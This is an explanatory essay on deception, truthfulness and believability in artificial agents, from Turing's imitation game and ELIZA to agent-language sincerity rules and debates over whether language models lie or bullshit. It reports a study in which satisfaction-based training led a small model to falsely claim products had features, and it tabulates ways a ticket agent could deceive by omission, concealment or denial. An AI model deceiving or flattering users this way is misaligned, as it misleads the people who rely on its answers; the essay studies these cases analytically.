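# Deception and Believability in Artificial Agents

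## Agents that are meant to be believed

An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses its actions, including what it says, based on its goals and its representation of the world. Since the 1960s, people have built programs that hold conversations, haggle over prices, teach, play characters in animated stories and keep their users company. Most of these programs need an audience that believes them, which can mean two things. The audience may respond to the agent as a character with goals, feelings and a life of its own. Such an agent has what researchers call believability, a term that Joseph Bates and his Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University borrowed from animators. The audience may also accept what the agent says, in which case it matters whether the agent is truthful, meaning that it says only what it believes to be true.

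Whether people respond to an agent as alive is a separate question from whether the agent says what it takes to be true. In May 2018 Google played a recording of Duplex, an extension of its voice assistant, booking an appointment at a hair salon in a synthetic voice that paused and hesitated as a person's would. According to Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, the salon's employee believed she was speaking with a real person and accepted the booking. Duplex may well have said what it took to be true, since it asked for an appointment and its instructions called for one. The hesitations were enough to give the employee a false belief about who had called her, without any false statement about the booking. Some commentators suspected that Google had doctored the recording, since the businesses never gave their names and nobody asked for a contact number, but the example illustrates the distinction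 even if the call was staged. A talking railway timetable, by contrast, reports what its database holds, and nobody takes it for a person.

### Turing's imitation game

The idea that a machine might prove itself by misleading someone is older than artificial intelligence as a field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who questions both, reads their typed answers and tries to work out which is the man. A tries to mislead C, so he may describe a woman's haircut when asked about the length of his hair. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but this doesn't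 help, since the man can type the same.

Turing then gave A's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing may not have intended the error, but slow and fallible arithmetic suits a machine imitating a man, since he noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slowness and inaccuracy at arithmetic.

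Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Language models have since passed that mark. In a 1952 radio debate quoted in *Turing and the evaluation of intelligence* (Bianchini, 2014), Turing dropped the man and the woman from the game. The machine has to "try and pretend to be a man", and it passes only if the pretence is reasonably convincing.

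Turing wanted a criterion for intelligence, and deception was his means of getting one. A machine succeeds in his game by what it leads the interrogator to believe, so a machine that answered every question truthfully, including whether it was a machine, would lose. The game also differs from the Duplex call in a way that matters for judging either, because Turing's interrogator has agreed to play and knows that one of the two players is trying to fool him, while the salon employee had not agreed to anything.

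### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a programmer who moved from General Electric to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that a simple program could get such a response. His first paper, in 1962, described a simple strategy for playing gomoku, a board game related to Go. Shrager (2024) points out in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that the strategy interested Weizenbaum less than the program's ability to create "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Four years later, he introduced ELIZA, a program that conversed through a typewriter connected to MIT's time-sharing computer.

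*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the program's whole procedure. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from them. For example, a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me" splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule drops the first part and inserts the third into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way, regardless of its meaning. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content, such as "Please go on", or a reworked version of something the user typed earlier.

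In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA, a woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and the program replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. The reply sounds sympathetic, but ELIZA feels no sorrow and has no record of her condition except the text she typed. The reply hardly counts as a lie either, since lying requires believing that what one says is false, and ELIZA had no beliefs about it.

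Much of the program's believability came from its setting. Weizenbaum wrote a script that imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns the patient's statements back into questions. He chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum insisted that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight that people go on to attribute to their conversation partner.

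His evidence that people made this contribution to a machine was informal. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and in a later article he wrote that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few moments at the typewriter. He did not say how many people reacted this way or for how long. The anecdotes support the modest claim that some people readily credit a very simple program with understanding. He claimed about that much when he wrote that ELIZA shows "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

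He also thought the illusion had limits, because people explain away odd replies for as long as they can, and then their image of the partner collapses. In *No Grice*, for example, Nijholt describes how his group wanted a virtual diary companion for soldiers back from Afghanistan and considered ALICE, a prize-winning conversation program. When a tester wrote that his vehicle had struck a landmine, ALICE replied that this was fascinating and that it would be nice if "our vehicle" struck one too. The group dropped the idea.

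Weizenbaum had meant to study how people give a program the benefit of the doubt and then stop believing in it. Citing the title of the 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript, Shrager argues that he built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and that its later fame as the first chatbot hid this purpose. The paper sketches experiments that would tell some subjects that a person is typing in another room, tell others that they face a machine, and degrade the program step by step to see when belief fails.

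People respond this way even when they know their partner is a machine. They wish voice assistants goodnight, for example, though they know the devices do not sleep. Natale calls the mechanism behind this "banal deception" and holds that it is inherent in conversational AI, at the mild end of a spectrum that has fraud at the other end. The observation seems right, but the label seems debatable. Someone who says goodnight to a loudspeaker and knows what it is need not hold any false belief, and seems more like a filmgoer enjoying a film.

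### Three kinds of system

Asking whether an artificial agent says what it believes requires a definition of belief that can apply to a machine. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) uses a functional definition based on earlier work by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi. A goal is a state that regulates behaviour. When the world as the agent perceives it differs from that state, the agent acts until the difference is gone. A belief is an assumption, conscious or not, that is represented in the agent and that the agent needs in order to choose goals, pick actions and check whether they worked. These definitions are deliberately undemanding, and they cover people, animals, machines and organisations. Saying that a program believes it is raining means that something inside the program represents rain and affects what the program does, but it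 implies nothing about an inner life.

The oldest kind of agent plans with explicit beliefs and goals. Its beliefs are sentences in a formal language, stored in a database, and its goals are sentences it tries to make true. Sklar, Parsons and Davies, in *When is it okay to lie?*, describe such agents arguing with one another. Each has a private store of beliefs and a public store of the statements it has made and is prepared to defend. Before sending a message, such as an assertion, a question or a challenge, an agent checks that the rules for that type of message allow it. This design is convenient for research because an engineer can read the private store and check whether a message agrees with it.

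An embodied conversational agent is an animated figure that communicates through speech, facial expressions, gaze and gesture. It usually has a store of beliefs and goals much like the one just described, often with a model of emotion or personality added. Algorithms, rather than an animator, turn these internal states into words and movements. Such an agent can mislead through its expressions and gestures as well as its words. For example, it can give accurate information about a delayed train while smiling, even though its emotion model registers anger.

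A language model has no such store. It is a network of numerical weights, trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next and then usually trained further to answer as an assistant or some other character. Its information about the world is spread across the weights, and its information about the current conversation is in the preceding text and the network activity that text produces. The model produces speech by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers cannot read its beliefs directly, so they infer them from its answers to many differently worded questions or from measurements of activity inside the network. Whether what they find should be called "belief" is disputed. The kinds of agent can also be combined, as when an animated figure takes its lines from a language model.

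### The sincerity assumption

For most of the period before language models, designers of talking programs assumed that a program's messages express what it represents as true. Researchers call this the sincerity assumption, and it came from the study of human conversation. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, trace it to the theory of speech acts, in which a person who asserts something commits himself to believing it. The philosopher Paul Grice included a similar rule in his maxims of cooperative talk, that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. Nijholt explains that such rules appealed to engineers because computers already had trouble with short, plain commands, and nobody wanted to add evasion and irrelevance.

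The assumption went into technical standards. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body for agent software, published a library of message types with formal definitions. In FIPA (2002) an agent *i* may send agent *j* the message "inform φ", where φ is some proposition, only under this condition:

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

The first half of the condition requires that *i* believes φ. The second requires that *i* does not already think *j* has an opinion about φ, whether firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif). The intended effect is that *j* also comes to believe φ (B*ⱼ*φ). On receiving the message, *j* is entitled to conclude that *i* believes φ and wants *j* to believe it. According to the standard, whether *j* then adopts the belief depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. However, the receiver cannot check whether the sender meets the condition,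 because it concerns the sender's internal state. In a footnote to two neighbouring message types, the standard acknowledges that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, "for example to protect confidential information", but places such cases outside the scope of the specification.

By then other researchers had made those cases their main subject. The call for papers for *Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies*, a workshop at AA'98 in Minneapolis (1998), criticised most agent models for assuming secure and reliable communication, which real life rarely provides. Castelfranchi predicted in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* that information systems would have to misinform unauthorised users to protect data. In *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (2003), De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues challenged that assumption by building a simulator of deceptive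 strategies, which they tried on a simplified version of Turing's game.

The clearest reason for the change came from commerce. A bidding agent that truthfully announces the most its owner will pay gives away its owner's bargaining position. A critic quoted by Sakama and colleagues concluded that an agent language that requires sincerity is unusable in electronic commerce, or in any kind of negotiation. A gentler reason came from teaching. Sklar and colleagues had worked with rules that barred agents from asserting anything they didn't believe. This made it simpler to let other agents contest an assertion until the agent that made it had proved it to their satisfaction. But a teacher may propose a wrong solution so that the pupil objects and has to explain why. The rules prevented this, so Sklar and colleagues relaxed them.

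These researchers no longer treated sincerity as guaranteed, but they kept it as the default. Poggi and colleagues ask why people do not follow the opposite rule and deceive unless they have some reason to tell the truth. They answer that if everybody did so, nobody could trust anybody, and the benefits of exchanging information would vanish. Speakers would also be unable to get what they want, since no hearer could tell what they were asking for. Deceivers need the default too. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999) summarises a paper for the Minneapolis workshop in which Firozabadi and Andrew Jones argued that a deception succeeds only if the victim takes the deceiver's message as good evidence for what it states.

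## Truthfulness and objective truth

A message can be bad evidence for what it states because the sender does not believe it, or because the sender believes it and is wrong. Truthfulness rules out only the first case, since a truthful agent says what it believes. Accuracy is agreement with the facts, and a belief can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone states it.

Suppose a station's information agent has a timetable in its database that gives a train's departure as 9:10. The railway has moved the train to 9:40, and nobody has updated the database. The agent therefore believes that the train leaves at 9:10. When a traveller asks about the train, the agent could give any of these answers:

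| The agent's answer | Agrees with its belief (9:10)? | Agrees with the fact (9:40)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before ten o'clock" | Yes | Yes | Truthful and true |
| "At 9:10" | Yes | No | Truthful and false |
| "At 9:40", to make the traveller late | No | Yes | Untruthful and true |
| "At 10:10", to make the traveller late | No | No | Untruthful and false |

The timetable in the agent's database wrongly lists a 9:40 train as leaving at 9:10. An agent that wants the traveller to miss her train adds half an hour to the listed time and tells her "9:40", which gets her to the platform on time. If a truthful agent had told her "9:10", she would have waited half an hour. Grading by actual departure times would therefore favour the untruthful agent. But that grade would poorly predict how the agents behave once somebody corrects the database, because the truthful agent will then give the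 right time and the untruthful one will name a later time. Better information corrects a truthful agent's false statements, but it only makes an untruthful agent better at misleading people.

An agent also has to distinguish belief from fact when it talks about other people. If the traveller says she believes her train leaves at 9:10, the agent can accurately report that she believes this, even though the belief is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports that when a user states a belief based on an incorrect claim, language models often fact-check the claim and fail to acknowledge that the user holds the belief.

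### Ptolemy and the shelduck

The traveller ended up with a true belief, so whether the agent that said "9:40" deceived her depends on which notion of truth applies. Poggi and colleagues, following earlier work by Castelfranchi and Poggi, use two notions and choose between them according to the deceiver's goal. When the deceiver consciously aims to keep someone from the truth, truth is subjective and means what the deceiver believes. In their example, Ptolemy was wrong to say that the earth was the centre of the universe, but he deceived nobody because he believed it. A person who says something she believes false is deceiving even if it turns out to be true. By this standard the saboteur deceived the traveller, if a program's goal can be treated as a conscious one.

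In other animals, deception is usually a biological function. A chameleon changes colour to hide while it hunts, and a shelduck pretends to limp so that a predator follows it and leaves the chicks alone. For these cases, Poggi and colleagues use an objective notion of truth, under which a belief is true if an all-knowing observer would see that it corresponds to the world. The change of standard makes sense because the shelduck's trick works whether or not the bird has any belief about its own leg. A biologist who calls the trick deceptive is comparing the predator's belief with the leg's actual condition.

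It is unclear which notion suits a machine. An agent whose stored beliefs can be read and which has an explicit goal of misleading someone resembles the human case, apart from the question of consciousness. A program that misleads people because its training rewarded it for keeping them happy may be closer to the shelduck. If nobody can establish what such a program believes, it can be judged only by the objective standard.

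### Sincerity and care

The philosopher Bernard Williams treated a similar pair as virtues, which he called Sincerity and Accuracy. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes. Accuracy, as Levine explains in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, means trying to work out what is true about the world and other people. According to a review of his last published book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Williams wanted to explain the value of truth rather than offer a theory of it, and he thought everyone shared the notion of truth he relied on.

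Williams's Accuracy is therefore a habit of inquiry, and a statement can be accurate in the ordinary sense without it. An agent that never checks whether its timetable is current lacks the virtue even when the timetable is right. The agent that said "9:10" was sincere, but whether it also showed Accuracy depends on whether it could have found out about the change and whether it made the effort.

Grice's maxim of quality covers both truthfulness and accuracy. Under it, speakers should try to make their contributions true, and should not say what they believe is false or what they lack adequate evidence for. The designers of agent languages kept the rule about belief but not the one about evidence, so an agent that gives train times from an out-of-date timetable it believes is correct fully complies with the FIPA standard.

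Castelfranchi and Poggi accept Grice's maxim but propose a broader norm, the "reciprocal altruism of knowledge". If A believes something that is relevant to one of B's goals, A should tell B. This norm requires more than sincerity. For example, if a traveler asks when a train leaves, an agent that gives the time but doesn't mention a platform change it knows about breaks the norm, even if it believes everything it says.

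### Indifference to truth

A liar has to keep track of what he believes to avoid saying it. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who doesn't keep track. *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, or whether the audience believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that such a speaker may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts or about his own beliefs, but he misrepresents "his enterprise" by appearing to tell people how things are when he is doing something else. Frankfurt thought this made bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

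An information agent of this kind would answer "9:25" without consulting its timetable, because travellers like a prompt reply. On another day it might say "9:10" or "9:40", which would match its belief or the facts only by luck. The indifference becomes apparent only over many answers, as a lack of connection between what the agent believes and what it says.

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They reason that if the program has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they must come from its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. Either way, it is indifferent to whether what it says is true. They call speech with this indifference "soft" bullshit and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases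 where the speaker also means to mislead people about what it is up to. They grant that the program will do better than chance, since true sentences are often likely continuations of a text, but they point out that good bullshit often contains some truth. They suspect that ChatGPT meets the harder definition too, but that claim depends on disputed views about what an intention is.

They also had a practical reason for preferring this word to "hallucination", the usual name for a model's false statements. "Hallucination" suggests that the program tries to report what it perceives but sometimes misperceives it, so better inputs should fix the problem. They thought such fixes had mostly failed.

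This argument is weakest where it moves from what a system was built for to how it works. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system with a goal other than truth may still track truth as a means to that goal. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people keep track of the truth in many areas because doing so helped. A network that has to predict the next word of an encyclopedia could likewise benefit from representing which sentences are true. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test. They would call an internal state belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model uses it in deciding what to output. The last condition matters most here, because a model that used its representation of truth to choose its words would be taking truth into account,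 even if it did so to predict text or please a user. Frankfurt's liar also takes truth into account for his own purposes, which is why Frankfurt didn't count him as a bullshitter.

Fisher raises a different objection: if a language model has no mind, it is unclear whether it says anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" in the trees, and something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. She therefore defines bullshit by how an answer is produced rather than by the speaker's attitude. A model bullshits "mindlessly" when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true or false. A model that predicts the next word without any check meets this definition, but one that compares its draft with outside sources does not, even if the sources are poor and the answer is false.

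In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an incident she had never heard of. ChatGPT described him misstepping during a countryside visit in the summer of 1992 and smiling good-naturedly. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher notes that other users could still get false stories from similar prompts, so her example shows that a model can give the better answer, but not that the problem had gone away.

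Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into a number, which they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question, which serves as an estimate of its belief. *y* is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. A sincere speaker has a correlation near +1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both have an index near 0. If the claims are unrelated to the beliefs, the correlation is near 0 and the index is near 1.

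They tested models as shopping assistants. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's private information either showed whether the cheapest product had it or had no entry for it. They then compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Where its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before the training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. Where the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The index rose by about 0.29. The model's estimated beliefs stayed largely intact, so it still had the information but reported it less often.

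That is good evidence that one kind of training can weaken the link between belief and statement, at least in small models that are now several generations old. It is less clear whether the result is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. A shop assistant who says yes to nearly every question, even when he knows the answer is no, would also get a high index, but most customers would call his false answers lies.

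The evidence suggests that stronger models are not generally indifferent to truth. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. Describing highly capable models as having beliefs proved useful, and predictability generally rose with capability. Such predictions should fail if a model's statements had no connection with anything it represented as true. The claim that language models are indifferent to truth by design therefore looks too strong, although the wrong training may make a given model indifferent.

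Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view, a model's "9:10" is neither true nor false, so it has no place in the table. But they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs. The traveller can therefore still ask her main question, which is whether the answer on her screen is a good guide to the train time.

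### The standard proposed in *Truthful AI*

Much of the literature on language models uses the same words with different meanings. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system "honest" if it states only what it believes, "truthful" if it states only what is true, and "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. For any statement S:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
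- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

In this vocabulary, the agent that says "9:10" is honest but not truthful, and the saboteur that says "9:40" makes a truthful statement dishonestly. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness by comparing a model's answers with the facts, while *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that never states anything and has no beliefs also counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers have to reward useful answers as well. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, since nobody can say much without sometimes being wrong.

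One proposal is to hold machines to a standard of accuracy, possibly with sincerity as an additional requirement. An evaluator can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. A rule that required only sincerity would give developers an incentive to build systems so opaque that nobody could show a mismatch between their statements and their beliefs. It could also miss falsehoods from systems made of many parts. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false, and a network of AI programs could do the same without any part of it saying something it disbelieves.

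They also describe a loophole they call "strategic delusion". Suppose the station café earns more when travellers arrive early, and its owner arranges for the agent to receive a timetable that lists every departure half an hour before its real time. The agent reports what it believes, so it passes any test of sincerity, but the travellers still come too early. Training could also give a system false beliefs without anyone planning it, if it rewarded the system both for being sincere and for saying something false.

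The first of these reasons has weakened since 2021, because researchers can now estimate what a model believes. But better estimates don't close the loophole. The shopping experiment offers little reassurance. Training there changed the model's claims much more than its beliefs, but it did not penalise a gap between the two, so it gave the model no incentive to believe its own false claims.

Since no system can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues aim their standard at "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The answer "9:10" would be negligent if the railway had published the new time where the agent could look it up, but not if the railway had told nobody. The system's motive is irrelevant. The developer or the person who deployed the system may be responsible, depending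 on who caused the failure.

The standard deliberately leaves out a great deal. An agent could mislead a traveller with carefully chosen truths and still comply. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds, or whether a trusted auditor would judge the conversation misleading. A false answer would break the standard. These questions help users who already suspect something, if the system knows enough to answer, but most travellers don't question the timetable information they are given.

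### Who decides what is true

Poggi and colleagues could appeal to an all-knowing observer because they were defining a word, but anyone who enforces an accuracy standard has to rely on fallible people and institutions. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take control of the body that judges statements and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that the body's honest mistakes could become doctrine that machines repeat to everyone.

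Evans and colleagues' main safeguard is to let machines say almost anything if they express enough doubt. On a disputed question, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, an evaluator would penalise an unqualified claim but accept a hedged one that mentions the disagreement. A machine could even say that the earth seems flat to it, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues admit that this could fill every answer with caveats, though they expect users to prefer systems that use few, and that hedging may not protect some people from a skilled deceiver. They recommend that the judging body hear evidence in favour of the disputed statement, publish much of its reasoning and treat many verdicts as provisional. Their models for this body include courts, Wikipedia, which takes in new information quickly, and prediction markets, which pay people for being right.

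Ptolemy's case shows why the permission to hedge matters. A panel of astronomers who shared his view would have passed a machine that put the earth at the centre of the universe and penalised one that flatly denied it. If allowed to hedge, the second machine could still have said that the earth seemed to go round the sun, as long as it added that most astronomers disagreed. It would, however, have had to state the correct view less confidently than the first machine stated the error.

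## Lying and deceiving, and whether a machine can do either

A standard that penalises false statements leaves an agent free to mislead people with true ones. Suppose the traveller asks whether the 9:40 has left, and the agent, which knows that the railway cancelled the train an hour ago, answers that it hasn't come in yet. The answer is true, and she keeps waiting. The agent has deceived her, but on the usual definition it has not lied. Lying requires more of a speaker than deceiving does, so a program might be able to deceive without being able to lie.

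### The conditions for a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted. It starts from the traditional definition, which has four conditions. To lie, a person must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it to be true.

To lie, a speaker must make a statement, using language or another conventional sign such as Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. Wearing a wig, faking a limp or smiling falsely does not meet this condition. Silence counts as a statement only where people already understand it as an answer. In 1987, for example, a Californian court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. By this condition, an animated agent can lie in what it says,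 but not by looking cheerful.

To lie, a speaker must also believe the statement is false, whether or not it is. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner of the Spanish Fascists tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there and is caught. The prisoner still lied because he believed his statement was false, which is also why the saboteur who said "9:40" was untruthful.

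To lie, a speaker must believe that the statement is addressed to a person who can understand it. A criminal who suspects that the FBI is tapping his phone and gives his partner a false pick-up time is trying to deceive the FBI but is not lying to it. Nobody can lie to a goldfish or, according to the encyclopedia, to a robot, though a customer who types false answers into a cash machine can lie to the bank's staff through it. Taken strictly, this condition would mean that two bidding programs cannot lie to each other, whatever they send. Studying lies between programs therefore requires replacing "person" with "agent" in the condition.

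Finally, the speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement itself. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman, "There are no informants in my organization", when he believes the henchman is one. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe the statement, but wants him to think that the boss does. By the traditional definition, the boss has tried to deceive the henchman but hasn't lied, which has led some philosophers to revise the definition.

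Others would drop the intention to deceive from the traditional definition of lying. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) gives an example of the kind they have in mind. Sally, who is married, leaves the office party with the colleague everyone knows to be her lover, and announces that she will drop the colleague off on the way home. Sally knows that nobody can be fooled, yet critics of the traditional definition call her statement a lie. Its defenders either deny that it is a lie or look for some intention to deceive. In experiments, most people call such bald-faced statements lies, but they also tend to say that the speaker meant to deceive, so these cases are weaker evidence against the traditional definition than they first seem.

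### Castelfranchi and Poggi's definition of deception

Poggi and colleagues use a definition of deception from Castelfranchi and Poggi that doesn't require a statement. Agent A deceives agent B when A has the goal that B believe something false, or fail to believe something true, on a matter relevant to B. A must also have the goal that B not know about this, and must use some means to bring about the false or missing belief. The means can be a sentence, a hypocritical handshake, a forged banknote or even doing nothing.

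The relevance condition keeps the definition of deception from covering every inaccuracy. If a McDonald's customer who ate a hot dog tells the cashier it was a hamburger, and the two cost the same, he has deceived nobody. The condition is especially useful for machines, because an information agent stores thousands of facts and leaves nearly all of them out of any given answer. Without the condition, each omission could count as deception.

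Deception differs from secrecy in that it requires the agent to hide its goal. A bidding agent that answers "I won't disclose my owner's limit" tries to keep the other side from forming a true and relevant belief, but does so openly. It deceives if it answers that its owner has set no limit when he has.

Poggi and colleagues distinguish six ways of deceiving. The table applies them to a ticket-selling agent whose goal is to sell a traveller a £30 ticket instead of the £10 one for the slow train.

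| Type | What the deceiver does | What the ticket agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves B ignorant of something B doesn't know | Quotes the £30 fare and never mentions the £10 one |
| Concealment | Acts, without communicating, to stop B from finding out | Deletes the £10 fare from the list before the screen lights up |
| Falsification | Gives B a false belief | Says that the £30 ticket includes a meal, which it doesn't |
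| Masking | Gives B a false belief in order to hide a true one | Covers the £10 fare with a notice that the slow train is full |
| Negation | Denies something true | Answers "No" when she asks if there is anything cheaper |
| False confirmation | Lets B's mistaken guess stand | Answers "Yes" when she says she supposes both trains cost the same |

Which of these works depends on what the traveller already believes. Silence is enough if she has never heard of the slow train, but if she has seen the £10 fare advertised, the agent must deny it or explain it away. Poggi and colleagues conclude that a deceiver needs a detailed theory of mind, meaning a model of what the other person believes. This is true of a deceiver who adapts to each victim, but a program that hides the cheap fare from everybody needs much less and will still deceive most of the people who didn't know about it.

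Omission and concealment are never lies on the traditional definition, because the agent states nothing. The agent's "No" is a lie. Falsification may or may not be a lie. A forged banknote, for example, misleads without stating anything.

### Misleading truths, failed lies and open pretence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a standard example of a misleading truth from two linguists. John asks his girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, because she believes what she said. By Castelfranchi and Poggi's definition, she has still deceived John if the matter is relevant to him, even though what she said was true. Some philosophers would also call her a liar, because she deliberately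 implied something she believed false. A designer who wants an agent to avoid misleading people this way would have to make it check what the listener will infer from each sentence, as well as whether the sentence matches the agent's beliefs.

A speaker with a reputation for lying can deceive by telling the truth. In a joke that Freud is said to have loved, a traveller on a train from Moscow says he is going to Pinsk. His companion calls him a liar for saying Pinsk so that people will think he is going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk.

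The definitions also differ on failed attempts. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. By Castelfranchi and Poggi's definition she is also deceiving Nicole, because their conditions concern A's goals and means and do not mention success. Ordinary usage tends to reserve "deceive" for attempts that succeed. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) report in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, holds that deception requires someone to have a false belief as a result. A researcher who counts an agent's attempts will therefore find more deception than one who counts the people it fooled, and both counts can be correct under their respective definitions.

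An ironic statement is not a lie, because the speaker believes it is false but doesn't intend the listener to believe it. Castelfranchi and Poggi class irony as "recitation", in which a speaker communicates something other than what he believes and also communicates that he doesn't believe it. Acting and fiction work in much the same way, and all three can be called "open pretence". An actor who says on stage that he has a month to live is not lying, but by the traditional definition he would be if he delivered the same line to make the audience think that he himself was dying.

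When an agent has a character, whether a statement is open pretence or a falsehood can depend on the setting. "I grew up in Lisbon" is pretence from the innkeeper in a computer game and a falsehood from a railway's help desk, even if the same program produced both. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. That account suits someone chatting with the innkeeper or saying goodnight to a smart speaker, but it poorly describes a traveller who reads a departure time and hurries to catch the train.

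Turing's imitation game falls between these cases. The interrogator knows that one player is pretending, but not which one. The machine can succeed only by hiding from him that it is the one pretending, so it deceives him, although he has agreed to this.

### Deception that nobody intended

Paro is a fur-covered robot seal that care homes use to calm and comfort older people. Sorell and Draper argued in 2017 that using it involves no deception. In their view, deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that the manufacturer had no such intention, but reply that some people still form the illusion that the robot feels or thinks, and that these people are deceived regardless of anyone's intentions.

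They reach this conclusion by looking at the deceived rather than the deceiver. One of their examples is the viceroy butterfly. It is edible but has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible, and it does not intend to deceive them. Another example comes from care homes, where carers sometimes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to stimulate memories and conversation. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

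The butterfly is a better example of deception than the doll. Its markings persist because they mislead birds, so misleading birds is their function. The doll has no such function, because a toymaker designed it for children who know what it is. If the doll deceives, so does a coat on a hook that looks like a burglar in the dark, and "deceive" means only "cause a false belief". That definition may suit Sharkey and Sharkey, who want to judge robots by their effects on people, but it doesn't distinguish a deceptive design from one that misleads by accident.

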